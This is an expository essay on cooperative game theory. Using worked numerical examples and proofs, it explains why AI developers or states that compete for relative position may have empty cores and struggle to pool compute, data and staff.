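# Why AI Developers and States That Compete for Relative Position Struggle to Pool Resources: Constant-Sum Payoffs and Empty Cores

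## Coalitions, pooling and the core

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve by acting together and how their members might divide the proceeds. One of its central concepts is the core, the set of divisions that no group of players would gain by abandoning. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who called such divisions "final settlements" in 1881, and to Donald Gillies, who rediscovered it in the 1950s and brought it into game theory.

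The concept applies to AI development. Suppose that three companies develop large AI models, and that each has computing power ("compute"), data and research staff. They would produce more by pooling these than they do separately, but there may be no division of the gains that all three would stick to.

Any two of the three companies can pool with each other and leave the third out. If two companies can do nearly as well as three, each pair could secure nearly the whole payoff by itself, and no division of the payoff gives all three pairs that much at once. This can happen even when a pool of all three produces more than any smaller arrangement. Companies or states can end up in this position because they want to be ahead of the others or are competing for one decisive prize, but ordinary profit-seeking can also lead to it, as in the numerical example below.

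### The terms

A *player* is any party that makes its own decisions and receives a payoff. The players here are three developers, A, B and C, and N = {A, B, C} is the set of all three. A *coalition*, S, is any group of players that can act together, whether one developer, a pair, or all three (the *grand coalition*). The *coalition value*, v(S), is the total payoff that S can secure for its members to divide, so v(AB) is what A and B can secure without C.

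Payoffs are *transferable* if players can pass them to each other one for one. A coalition can then split its value however it likes, as long as the members' shares add up to no more than v(S). This requires what Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, call "an ideal money, free from income effects or transfer costs". Cash payments between companies come fairly close. It is less clear that one state could compensate another for a loss of security in the same way.

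A game is *superadditive* if two separate coalitions never lose total value by joining: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common. It is *essential* if the grand coalition is worth more than the sum of what its members can each get alone: v(N) > v(A) + v(B) + v(C). Dehez and Pacini (2024) point out in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* that the players in an essential game can divide v(N) so that each gets more than it could make alone. With two players, such a division gives neither a reason to leave, but with three, a pair may still be able to make more by leaving together.

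A division gives each player i a share xᵢ, and x(S) is the sum of the shares of coalition S's members. A coalition S *blocks* a division if it can secure more for its members by leaving: v(S) > x(S). The *core* is the set of divisions of the grand coalition's value that no coalition blocks: x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

Serrano points out that assigning a value to S assumes the players outside S cannot stop it from getting that value. This assumption matters a good deal for rivals, because what A and B earn together may well depend on what C does next. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, assumed the worst case. They defined v(S) as the most that S can guarantee its members against the most damaging response from everyone else, as Narahari (2012) explains in *Coalitional Games*. The outsiders might not want to respond this way, since it could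 hurt them too, so the worst case can understate what a pair would get by leaving. With v(N) fixed, lower values for the pairs make blocking harder, so if the core is empty on these cautious values, it is also empty on more generous ones. In *Games in Coalitional Form*, Kalai (2007) mentions another approach that lets a coalition's value vary with how the outsiders group themselves, but he describes the literature on such games as not highly developed.

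### Three developers and six units

Suppose that each of three developers produces 1 alone, any pair produces 3, and all three together produce 6. The units could be billions of dollars of profit. Each developer cares only about the amount it receives.

The game is superadditive because two lone developers make 2 separately and 3 as a pair, and a pair and a lone developer make 4 separately and 6 together. It is essential because all three make 6 together, which is more than the 3 they make in total alone. The equal split, (2, 2, 2), is in the core because no coalition can block it. A developer that left would drop from 2 to 1, and a pair that left would drop from 4 to 3.

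The core contains every division of the 6 units that gives each developer between 1 and 3. No developer will accept less than 1, and none can take more than 3 because the other two must receive at least 3 between them. The division (3, 2, 1) is in the core although A gets three times as much as C, since a division can be stable without being fair. The division (4, 1, 1) is not in the core, because B and C receive 2 between them and could secure 3.

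Now suppose a pair is worth 5 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged, perhaps because two developers' compute is enough for most of the joint project. The game is still superadditive, since 5 is more than 1 + 1 and 6 is no less than 5 + 1. But the equal split is no longer in the core, because it gives a pair 4 when the two could secure 5 on their own.

Could some unequal split do better? Give A and B what they want, with (2.5, 2.5, 1). Then A and C receive 3.5 between them and could secure 5, for instance with 3 for A and 2 for C. If they do that, B is alone with 1 and can offer C an even split of 5, which is better for both of them. The trouble is general, and the proof is a matter of adding up. A division in the core would have to satisfy

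x_A + x_B ≥ 5,  x_A + x_C ≥ 5,  x_B + x_C ≥ 5.

Each developer's share appears in two of these three lines, so adding the lines gives 2(x_A + x_B + x_C) ≥ 15. The shares would have to total at least 7.5, but the developers have only 6, so the core is empty.

The core can be empty even when the third developer adds something to the pool. When each pair is worth 5, a pair and a lone developer already produce 6 between them, so the grand coalition adds nothing and the game is constant-sum. If each pair is worth 4.5 instead, a pair and a lone developer produce 5.5, and breaking up the pool destroys half a unit. The core is still empty, because satisfying every pair requires a total of 6.75 and the pool produces only 6. *Stability in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) gives an example with unequal players: each makes 0 alone, the pairs make 7, 6 and 5, and all three make 8. Admitting the third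 player would raise the pairs' totals by 1, 2 and 3 units respectively, but the core is empty because satisfying every pair requires a total of 9.

In the original game, the first developer to join the coalition adds 1, the second adds 2 and the third adds 3. When pairs are worth 5, they add 1, 4 and 1, so nearly all the gain from cooperation comes when the second member joins, and any developer can be that member. A game is *convex* if a player never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Endriss goes through Lloyd Shapley's proof that every convex game has a non-empty core, but some games that aren't convex have one too. When pairs are worth 4, for example, the developers add 1, 3 and 2, which is not convex, and the core still contains one division. Dehez and Pacini calculate that only 30% of superadditive three-player games with a core are convex, if all pair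 values are equally likely.

The game with pairs worth 5 is equivalent to the three-player majority game, in which any two players can vote themselves the whole prize. Dehez and Pacini put games on a common scale by subtracting from each coalition's worth what its members make alone, then dividing by what remains of v(N) after the same subtraction. On that scale, a pair is worth (5 − 2)/(6 − 3) = 1, the same as the grand coalition. Kalai points out that among any three numbers that sum to one, some two sum to less than one, so some pair can always do better on its own.

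### When a core exists

These examples suggest that whether the core is empty depends on how large the pair values are relative to v(N). Olga Bondareva in 1963 and, independently, Shapley in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967) found the exact condition for any number of players.

Suppose each developer divides its whole time among the coalitions it belongs to, and all members of a coalition give it the same fraction of their time. A coalition that runs half the time produces half its value. The Bondareva-Shapley theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if no such part-time schedule produces more than the grand coalition does full-time. Let λ_S ≥ 0 be the fraction of time that coalition S runs, so that for each developer the fractions for the coalitions containing it sum to 1. The condition is that Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every such schedule. Game theorists call a game that meets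 this condition *balanced*.

With three players there is one schedule to worry about, in which each developer spends half its time in each of its two pairs. It produces half the sum of the pair values, so the condition becomes

v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC) ≤ 2v(N).

Dehez and Pacini list four further inequalities for three players, all of which hold in any superadditive game. The table applies the condition to the developers, with a lone developer worth 1 and the grand coalition worth 6 throughout.

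| Value of each pair | Output of the half-time schedule | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | every division that gives each developer 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 6 | (2, 2, 2) only |
| 4.5 | 6.75 | empty |
| 5 | 7.5 | empty |

Narahari (2012) illustrates the borderline case in *The Core* with an old example about a house. An owner values her house at 1 million rupees, and two buyers, with 2 million in cash each, value it at 2 million. Every pair is worth 4 million and all three are worth 6 million. The only division in the core is 2 million each, so the owner sells at the highest price either buyer would pay. If every pair were worth slightly more and all three were still worth 6 million, the core would be empty.

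One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a division x is in the core, we can multiply each requirement x(S) ≥ v(S) by the weight λ_S and add the results. Each player's share then appears on the left with a total weight of 1, so the left side is v(N), and no schedule can produce more than that. The other half needs linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best value of a sum under linear constraints, which shows that the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition always equals the largest output of any part-time schedule. Narahari calculates both for a majority game over a prize of 300 and gets 450 each time. For the developers with pairs worth 5, both are 7.5. The theorem therefore shows how large the gap is as well as whether there is one. Another 1.5 units, from a subsidy for instance, would be just enough to restore a core.

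With more players, there are more schedules to check. Shapley and Shubik give one for four players in which the first spends a third of its time paired with each of the other three, who spend their remaining two-thirds together as a trio. A pool of four developers could pass every test on pairs and still have an empty core because one of its trios can secure too much on its own.

Kalai calls games with an empty core "not unusual". In a three-player game on Dehez and Pacini's scale, where v(N) = 1 and a lone player is worth 0, a core exists when the three pair values sum to at most 2. If each pair value were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the sum would exceed 2 one time in six, leaving the core empty. The payoffs of AI developers are not random, but empty cores are clearly not a mathematical rarity.

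### What an empty core means

When the core is empty, for every way of dividing v(N), some coalition could secure more for its members by leaving. Serrano describes this as "a situation of strong instability". Better bargaining cannot fix the problem, because no division is stable. Even then, pooling can produce the most in total, as it does for the three developers when each pair is worth 4.5.

The developers may still reach an agreement when the core is empty. Narahari, drawing on the economist Roger Myerson, gives two reasons why players might settle on a division outside the core. They may have signed a contract that no one can leave without the others' consent, so a pair that could do better on its own cannot leave. Or, if contracts do not bind, they may fear that leaving would eventually make them worse off. Suppose pairs are worth 5 and the three developers split the total equally,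 getting 2 each. A could leave with B and get 2.5. But C, now alone with 1, would have reason to offer B more than 2.5, and A could end up with 1, so a cautious A might well keep the equal split.

The predictive value of an empty core therefore depends on how freely coalitions can form and break up. Serrano's reading assumes that any group can form at any time, in which case a division outside the core should not last. Where contracts bind or the order of the talks is fixed, the outcome depends on those details and not on the core alone. Narahari observes that even when the core is non-empty, some forms of bargaining allow a coalition to obstruct an attempt to reach a division inside it. This means developers may have a stable split available and still fail to agree on it.

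## Why constant-sum games have empty cores

When each pair of developers is worth 5 and a lone developer is worth 1, a pair and the remaining developer produce 6 in total, the same as all three together. A game is *constant-sum* if this equality holds however the players divide into two camps: v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N) for every coalition S, where N∖S means everyone outside S. One camp can therefore gain from a better position only what the other camp loses.

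Constant-sum values arise whenever players compete for a fixed total, such as a contract of fixed size. Suppose a coalition S plays against everyone else. Because the total is fixed, whatever S loses, the outsiders gain. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most S can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff the outsiders can hold it to. The outsiders can therefore guarantee themselves the rest, so the two values add up to the total.

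The worst-case definition of v(S) is also more believable in constant-sum games than in others, where a player might have to lose 1,000 to stop another from getting 10. When the total is fixed, the players outside S maximize their combined payoff by minimizing S's.

*Every essential constant-sum game has an empty core.* To prove this theorem, suppose some division x is in the core, pick any player i, and write N∖i for everyone except i.

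1. The others must receive at least what they could secure without i: x(N∖i) ≥ v(N∖i).
2. The game is constant-sum, so v(N∖i) = v(N) − v(i).
3. Player i gets what the others leave: xᵢ = v(N) − x(N∖i) ≤ v(i).
4. Player i will not accept less than v(i), so xᵢ = v(i) exactly.
5. This holds for every player, so the shares add up to the sum of the stand-alone values. But they must add up to v(N), which is larger in an essential game. No such division exists.

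In an essential constant-sum game, the total payoff exceeds the sum of the players' stand-alone values, so dividing all of it gives at least one player more than its stand-alone value. The other players can secure more by leaving that player out.

Step 4 of the proof is unnecessary, because the upper limits in step 3 already add up to less than the total to be divided. The proof also doesn't use coalitions of intermediate size. With 20 players, whatever division is proposed, at least one of the 20 groups of 19 will block it. The constant-sum condition therefore only has to hold between each single player and the rest, not for every coalition, as the theorem assumes.

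When each pair of developers is worth 5, each developer can get at most 6 − 5 = 1. The three can therefore get at most 3 units in total, but they have 6 to divide.

### The majority game

The standard example is the three-player majority game, the first three-player game von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed in their 1944 book. Any two players can award themselves a prize of 1, and a player alone gets 0. *An Extension of the Core Solution Concept* (Gómez, 2003) describes the same game as three men stuck in the desert with a valuable trunk that takes two to carry. The third man adds no value, and any of the three could be the one left out.

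The game is constant-sum because a pair gets 1 and the player outside it gets 0. It is essential because the three players together get 1, which is more than the 0 + 0 + 0 they get alone. By step 3, no player can have more than 1 − 1 = 0 in a core division, but the shares must add up to 1, so the core is empty.

Suppose that A and B agree to split the prize equally, and then the offers start.

| Agreement | A | B | C |
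|---|---|---|---|
| A and B split the prize | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C offers B three-quarters | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| A offers C three-quarters | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| B offers A half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each new agreement makes both of its parties better off than they were under the previous one, yet after three changes the players are back at the first agreement. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, describes the core as the outcomes from which "there is no tendency to move away", and the majority game has no such outcomes.

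The cycle depends on side payments. C can draw B away from A only by offering B more than half the prize, which leaves C with less than half. If a rule forced any winning pair to share the prize equally, B would get 1/2 with either partner and have no reason to switch. Aumann counts a coalition as blocking only if every member gets more, so all three equal two-way splits would be in the core. The theorem is therefore about payoffs that players can transfer. States that compete over something they cannot transfer in small amounts might escape the cycle, although the one left out would still get nothing.

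Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked mostly with zero-sum games, in which the constant total is zero. Every essential zero-sum game has an empty core. Their own theory defines stability as a property of a whole set of divisions.

### When pooling everyone is wasteful

An empty core can also have a much simpler cause, which is easy to confuse with this one. Suppose that overhead from merging all three developers' work limits their joint output to 5.5, while a pair still produces 5 and a lone developer 1. A core division would have to give any pair at least 5 and the third developer at least 1, for a total of at least 6, but only 5.5 units are available. In general, the core is empty if v(S) + v(N∖S) is greater than v(N) for even one coalition S. Superadditivity then fails because S and N∖S produce less as the grand coalition than they do separately.

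In that case the players should not all pool their resources. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of agents who hold resources and face several identical tasks. The grand coalition completes only one task, even when the agents have enough resources for more. Suppose four developers have a data centre each, any two data centres can train a model worth 1, and all four together would still train only one. The developers do better as two pairs, which produce 2 in total. If each developer takes 1/2, every possible pair already has the 1 it could secure, so nobody has a reason to leave. Bachrach and colleagues call the set of such outcomes, in which the players choose the teams as well as the shares, the CS-core.

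Splitting into teams doesn't make a stable outcome possible in an essential constant-sum game if the game is superadditive, as it is when the values come from competition over a fixed total. In such a game, separate teams can't produce more than v(N) between them. A stable outcome would have to give the players v(N) in total and satisfy every coalition, so it would be in the core, which is empty. In the majority game, for example, A and B can form a team without C, but C can then offer one of them a larger share to switch.

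Carelessly chosen numbers can make one cause of an empty core look like the other. Gómez also considers a version with one trunk and more than three men, where any group of two or more is worth 1. With four men, two separate pairs are then worth 2 in total, although there is only one trunk. The core is empty partly because these numbers count the trunk twice. Anyone who models a race for a single prize has to decide what happens when two coalitions both pursue it, or the model will make splitting up look better than it is.

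### Where a core survives

With two players, the constant-sum condition requires that v(A) + v(B) = v(AB), so the game cannot be essential. The core contains only one division, which gives each player what it would have made alone. For example, if two developers make 1 each alone and 2 together, the only division in the core gives each of them 1. If they made 3 together, the game would no longer be constant-sum, and any division of the 3 that gave each developer at least 1 would be in the core.

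The same happens with any number of players if the game is *additive*, meaning that every coalition is worth the sum of what its members make alone. If each of three developers makes 1 alone, any pair makes 2 in total, and all three together make 3, the only division in the core is (1, 1, 1), which gives each developer what it would make without pooling.

A game in which one player can win alone has a core, but it is also additive. Suppose A is so far ahead of B and C that it takes a prize of 1 whatever they do. Then any coalition that includes A is worth 1, and any coalition without A is worth 0. The game is additive because the players' separate values sum to the value of the full coalition (1 + 0 + 0 = 1). The core contains one division, (1, 0, 0), and A gains nothing by joining with B and C.

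These are all the same exception. Any superadditive game in which the stand-alone values add up to v(N) is additive, because a coalition worth more than the sum of its members' stand-alone values would leave the other players less than they could get alone. So a superadditive constant-sum game has either an empty core or a core with a single division, in which no player gains from pooling.

It matters here that a player can win alone, not just that the others can't win without it. Gómez gives another example in which one person holds a left glove, two others each hold a right glove, and only a pair is worth anything. This game is essential and has a core, which gives the owner of the left glove everything. The game isn't constant-sum, because the owner of the left glove gets 0 alone and the other two get 0 together, while all three together can make a pair.

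The owner of the left glove is a *veto player*, someone without whom no coalition can win. Bachrach and colleagues state a well-known result for games in which every coalition either wins 1 or gets 0, and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Such a game has a non-empty core if and only if it has a veto player, and the divisions in the core share the whole prize among the veto players. If the game is also constant-sum, then whenever the players split into two camps, exactly one camp wins. Since the other players cannot win without a veto player, the veto player must be able to win alone. The core is therefore non-empty only if one player can beat all the others combined.

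### Games that are nearly constant-sum

Few real situations are exactly constant-sum. Developers who pool their research will probably produce at least something that they would not have produced apart. But the core can stay empty even when payoffs depart quite a lot from constant-sum.

Let d(i) = v(N) − v(N∖i) − v(i). This is what the players gain when i joins everyone else, compared with i working alone and the others working together. In a constant-sum game, every d(i) is zero. Otherwise, step 3 of the proof changes slightly:

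xᵢ ≤ v(N) − v(N∖i) = v(i) + d(i).

A core division can now give each player its stand-alone value plus d(i), and no more. Adding these limits up, the core is empty whenever

Σ d(i) < v(N) − Σ v(i).

The right-hand side is the *surplus*, the amount the grand coalition makes beyond the players' total stand-alone values. The core is non-empty only if the n players add, on average, at least 1/n of the surplus each when they are the last to join.

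The three developers have a surplus of 6 − 3 = 3, so a core requires each to add at least 1 beyond its value alone. When pairs are worth 4.5, each adds only d(i) = 6 − 4.5 − 1 = 0.5. Together they add 1.5, half of the 3 that a core requires.

In a superadditive game with three players, the core is nonempty exactly when the game passes the test, because the test rearranges into the Bondareva-Shapley condition. With four or more players, a game that fails still has an empty core, but a game that passes may have one too, because smaller coalitions can still block.

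Suppose one strong developer and three weak ones each make 0 alone. The strong developer makes 9 with any one or two of the weak ones, any two weak ones make 0 together, all three make 2, and all four developers make 10. For the strong developer, d = 10 − 2 = 8, and for each weak one, d = 10 − 9 = 1. These add up to 11, more than the surplus of 10, so the game passes the test. But in any core allocation, the strong developer and each weak one must receive at least 9 between them. Since the payoffs total 10, these three requirements together mean the strong developer must receive at least 8.5. That leaves at most 1.5 for the weak developers, who could make 2 by themselves, so the core is empty even though the group would lose 8 of its 10 without the strong developer.

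### Measuring the shortfall

Some games with empty cores are much closer than others to having a nonempty core. The two main measures of this distance are the smallest penalty for leaving the coalition of all players, and the smallest reward for staying in it, that would make the core nonempty.

For the first, charge every coalition a fixed amount ε for leaving. A division is then stable if x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than the grand coalition. The *least core* is the set of divisions that are stable at the smallest charge for which any are. In the majority game, the requirements for the three pairs add up to

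2(x_A + x_B + x_C) ≥ 3 − 3ε.

The shares total 1, so ε must be at least 1/3. The equal split, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is the only division that achieves this minimum. Each pair holds 2/3 and would get 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 by leaving.

The second measure is the *cost of stability*, Bachrach and colleagues' term for the smallest outside payment to the grand coalition that makes the core non-empty. The players receive the payment only if nobody leaves. For the majority game, it is 1/2. The players then have 1.5 to divide, which is the smallest total that can satisfy every pair, and each can take 1/2.

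The subsidy is larger than the charge only because it is split among all three players. A subsidy of 1/2 gives each player another 1/6, and so each pair another 1/3, which equals the charge on a pair that leaves.

Gómez reaches the same answer through a guessing game. For the three men and the trunk, one player picks a man while the other picks a group that could carry the trunk. The first player wins 1 if the man is in the group. The second does best to pick a pair at random, so the first wins an average of 2/3. Gómez proves that dividing 1 by this average always gives the factor by which v(N) must grow to produce a core. Here the factor is 3/2, so the prize must grow from 1 to 1.5.

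He also suggests treating the extra half as a loan that the players divide and then repay in proportion to their shares. This helps them choose a reasonable division but doesn't make it stable. After repaying 1/6 each, the three are back at 1/3 and any two can still do better by leaving, so an outside payment stabilises the pool only if the players keep it.

For the developers, both measures can be calculated from the value of a pair, since each developer's stand-alone value is always 1 and the grand coalition's value is always 6.

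| Value of each pair | Sum of the d(i) | Surplus | Smallest charge for leaving | Smallest subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | none needed | none needed |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | none needed | none needed |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

The subsidy column also follows from the test above. A subsidy raises the surplus by its amount, but it also raises every d(i) by that amount, because the players lose it if any one of them leaves. It must therefore be at least (surplus − Σ d(i))/(n − 1). When pairs are worth 5, this is 3/2 = 1.5.

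The cost of stability can also separate the two causes of an empty core. Bachrach and colleagues show that the subsidy must be at least the amount by which the most the players could produce in separate teams exceeds v(N). When overhead reduces the three developers' output to 5.5 and pairs are still worth 5, that amount is 0.5, but the subsidy needed is 7.5 − 5.5 = 2. Of this subsidy, 0.5 makes up for the waste, and the other 1.5 is the cost of stability in the constant-sum game that remains. In the majority game nothing is wasted, so the whole subsidy is of the second kind.

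The outside payment needed to keep a pool stable can grow with the number of players. If n players have one vote each and q votes win a prize of 1, Bachrach and colleagues calculate a cost of stability of n/q − 1. Under simple majority rule, this is 1/2 for three players, 2/3 for five, and about 0.98 for 101, nearly as much as the prize itself. They also prove that the cost of stability in a superadditive game is at most (√n − 1) times v(N), the value of the full pool, and some large games come close to this limit. The limit is about 73% of the pool's value for three players and nine times its value for 100.

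## Payoffs that depend on being ahead

A company may care how much its rivals make as well as how much it makes itself. If it cares enough about what its rivals make, the core can become empty even though the technology is unchanged and pooling still produces the most.

### A linear model

Let πᵢ be what player i makes, in money or any other material payoff, and suppose that its utility is

uᵢ = πᵢ − θ × (average payoff of the other players).

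The *positional weight*, θ, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the player cares only about what it makes. At 1 it cares only about its lead over the average rival. The formula can also be written as

uᵢ = (1 − θ)πᵢ + θ(πᵢ − average payoff of the others),

so a player with θ = 0.3 puts 70% of the weight on its own payoff and 30% on its lead.

Each player's payoff counts in full toward its own utility and lowers the utility of each of the n − 1 others by θ/(n − 1) of that payoff. All the players' utilities therefore sum to (1 − θ) times total output. At θ = 1 the sum is zero, however much the players produce.

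Side payments still transfer utility one for one. If A pays B one unit, A's payoff falls by 1 and the average payoff of its rivals rises by 1/(n − 1), so A loses 1 + θ/(n − 1) in utility. B gains the same amount, and no other player's utility changes because the average payoff of its rivals stays the same. The tests for an empty core therefore still apply.

Economists have used objectives of this kind for competing firms. *Relative Performance and R&D Competition* (Matsumura, Matsushima and Cato, 2009) models two firms that care about relative profits as well as their own. *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior* (Matsumura and Matsushima, 2012) finds that collusion becomes less stable as firms put more weight on relative performance, which the paper uses to represent stronger competition. The model concerns whether two firms keep to a cartel and does not address the core, but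 it also suggests that caring about relative position makes cooperation harder to sustain.

### The three developers again

In the earlier example, each developer makes 1 alone, a pair makes 3, and all of them together make 6. The numbers here and in the rest of the examples are illustrations, not estimates or results from a published model.

The grand coalition's total utility is 6 − 6θ. If A and B leave, they make 3 together and C makes 1. Each member of the pair loses utility equal to θ/2 times the combined payoffs of its partner and C. These losses total 1.5θ for the partners' payoffs and θ for C's, so the pair's total utility is 3 − 2.5θ. A lone developer facing a pair has a utility of 1 − 1.5θ.

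With three players, the core is non-empty only if the three pair values add up to no more than twice the value of the grand coalition:

3(3 − 2.5θ) ≤ 2(6 − 6θ), which gives θ ≤ 2/3.

| θ | All three | A pair | Total needed to satisfy every pair | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | many divisions |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 2 | 3 | many divisions |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 | equal split only |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.5 | empty |
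| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | empty |

Under the equal split each developer makes 2, so with θ = 0.8 its utility is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. If A and B leave and share their 3 units equally, each makes only 1.5, but the average payoff of its rivals falls from 2 to 1.25, so its utility rises to 0.5. Both prefer this, although total output drops from 6 to 4. C is left with 1 and a utility of −0.2, so it has a strong reason to offer A or B a better deal.

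At θ = 1, a pair is worth 0.5 and the developer it leaves out is worth −0.5, which add up to the grand coalition's 0. The game is then constant-sum and essential, so its core is empty by the theorem about such games. In the linear model, the core can also be empty at values of θ well below 1.

If only output counts, this game is convex, which guarantees a core. When the developers also care about position, the first, second and third to join add 1 − 1.5θ, 2 − θ and 3 − 3.5θ in utility. Above θ = 0.4 the third adds less than the second, so convexity no longer guarantees a core.

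### The general threshold

In a symmetric game, where the players are interchangeable, the core is non-empty exactly when it contains the equal split, so it is enough to check that one division. *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities* (Abe and Funaki, 2018) proves this even for games in which a coalition's value depends on how the outsiders group themselves.

Suppose s of the n players leave the pool. Let c be the output each of them gives up on average by leaving, and let g be the lead each gains over the average outsider. They can block the equal split if

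θ × (n − s)/(n − 1) × g > (1 − θ) × c.

The fraction (n − s)/(n − 1) is the share of a leaver's rivals who are outsiders. It matters because leaving with a partner does nothing to put a player ahead of that partner. If c is not negative for any coalition, the core survives up to the smallest value of

θ* = c / (c + g(n − s)/(n − 1))

among the coalitions that would gain a lead. For a pair of the three developers, c = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and g = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so θ* = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, as before.

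Concern for position therefore doesn't empty a core by itself. Suppose that each developer makes 1 alone, a pair makes 2 and all three together make 3. If a pair leaves, each member makes 1, the same as the outsider, so the pair gains no lead. The equal split is in the core at every θ, including 1. Pooling adds nothing in that game. Now suppose that all three together make 6, perhaps because the project needs every developer's data, and the other payoffs don't change. Pooling then doubles output, but a pair that leaves still gains no lead over the third developer, so the core survives at every θ.

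Developers struggle to pool resources when they care about being ahead and subgroups of them can get ahead. In the table, a lone developer always makes 1 and the full pool always makes 6, so only the amount a pair makes changes.

| Output of each pair | Given up by each leaver (c) | Lead gained (g) | Core is empty when θ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | never |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
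| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a pair makes 4, even the slightest concern for position empties the core. When a pair makes 3, the core is empty only if concern for position exceeds a threshold of 0.67. A more productive pool raises this threshold, but by less and less. If all three developers together made 9 instead of 6, the threshold would rise to 0.86, and they would have to make 18.75 to raise it to 0.95.

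More players can lower the threshold. Suppose the pattern 1, 3, 6 continues, with each new member adding one more unit than the last, so that four developers make 10 and five make 15. The tightest constraint always comes from the coalition of all but one developer, and the threshold is (n − 1)/(2n − 3). It is 0.6 for four developers, 0.53 for ten, and approaches 0.5 as the number grows.

All of this assumes that every player has the same θ. Suppose instead that only A cares about position. When A and B leave the three-way pool, total output falls by 2. If A's own payoff stays the same, its two rivals lose 2 between them, and A's utility rises by θ. A would therefore accept a payoff up to δ = θ/(1 + θ/2) lower, since every unit it gives up goes to B. To keep a pair from leaving, the pool must give that pair 3 units plus δ for each member who cares about position. The requirements for the three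 pairs add up to 9 + 2δ if one developer cares, 9 + 4δ if two do, and 9 + 6δ if all three do. The pool can meet them as long as the sum is at most 12. Even at θ = 1, where δ is 2/3, the first two sums are 10.3 and 11.7, and only the last, 13, is too large. In this example, the core can be empty only if all three developers care about position.

### What the outsiders do next

In the original model, the value v(S) of a coalition S depended only on its members. Once players care about their rivals' payoffs, v(S) also depends on what the players outside S earn, and therefore on what they do after S leaves. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024), in *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities*, call games of this kind games with externalities, or games in partition function form.

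The core therefore has no single definition. Each assumption about the remaining players gives different coalition values and hence a different core, as *A Generalised λ-Core Concept* (2024) notes.

Abe and Funaki list the main ways outsiders might react when a group leaves. The outsiders might split up into single players, merge into one coalition, or regroup in whatever way hurts the leavers most or helps them most. They might also stay in the groups they were in, which is the case Abe and Funaki study.

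With three players, the choice makes no difference to a pair, because the one outsider has nobody to regroup with, but it can make a large difference with four. Suppose each of four developers makes 1 alone, a pair makes 4, a trio makes 5 and all four make 10. When a pair leaves, the remaining two make 4 in total if they stay together and 2 if they split up.

If the two remaining developers stay together, the pair that leaves gains no lead, so pairs never block the equal split. The core stays nonempty until trios start to block the equal split, at about θ = 0.79. If the remaining two split up, each leaver makes 2 while each outsider makes 1, and pairs block once θ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. At θ = 0.6, the pool is therefore stable if potential leavers expect the other two to stay together, and unstable if they expect them to split up.

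It seems better here to assume that the remaining pair stays together, because the two make twice as much that way and now have a rival pair to keep up with. Assuming that they split up makes more sense if the pool's contract dissolves when anyone leaves, or if the leavers took something the others needed to work together.

The assumption of a split also produces a strange result for the original three developers. Because a lone developer's rivals are assumed to be alone too, it is worth 1 − θ rather than 1 − 1.5θ. A pair and a lone developer are then worth (3 − 2.5θ) + (1 − θ) = 4 − 3.5θ in total. This exceeds the grand coalition's 6 − 6θ when θ is above 0.8, so superadditivity fails, as if pooling had become wasteful. The core is already empty by then, since it disappears at θ = 2/3.

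The failure comes from adding up values from two situations that can't both occur, not from any waste. The pair's value is calculated with A and B working together, while C's value is calculated with them working separately. When A and B pair up and C works alone, their utilities add up to 4 − 4θ, less than 6 − 6θ at every θ below 1. Bloch and van den Nouweland prove in *Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games* that the pessimistic rule, in which the outsiders regroup in the way that is worst for the leavers, is the only rule that generates superadditive games. In the linear model, the outsiders hurt the leavers most by merging, because merging maximizes the outsiders' total output. They would also choose to merge for their own benefit.

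Spite and self-interest no longer lead outsiders to the same choice if they can do more than regroup. The worst-case definition of v(S), or α-value, allows them to take any action that lowers the leavers' payoff. So does Robert Aumann's β-value, from 1959, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a coalition. Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and Pessimistic Approaches for Cooperative Games*, object that both definitions treat outsiders as trying to hurt the coalition. They prefer to assume that outsiders maximise their own joint benefit, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out.

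Concern for position weakens this objection, because a player that wants to be ahead does gain from hurting its rivals. Suppose C, left out by A and B, can destroy one unit of their output, for example through lawsuits or by poaching their staff, but loses 0.25 itself. A and B then make 0.5 less on average, so C's net gain is 0.5θ − 0.25. The threat is credible only when θ is above 0.5.

A credible threat of retaliation can keep the pool together. If A and B left and C retaliated, A and B would have 2 units and C would have 0.75. The pair would then be worth 2 − 1.75θ and would block the equal split only above θ = 8/9. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the same concern with rank that tempts a pair to leave also makes the third developer's retaliation credible enough to deter it. This works only if C can do more harm than it suffers. If A and B could damage C at as little loss to themselves, leaving would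 become more attractive again.

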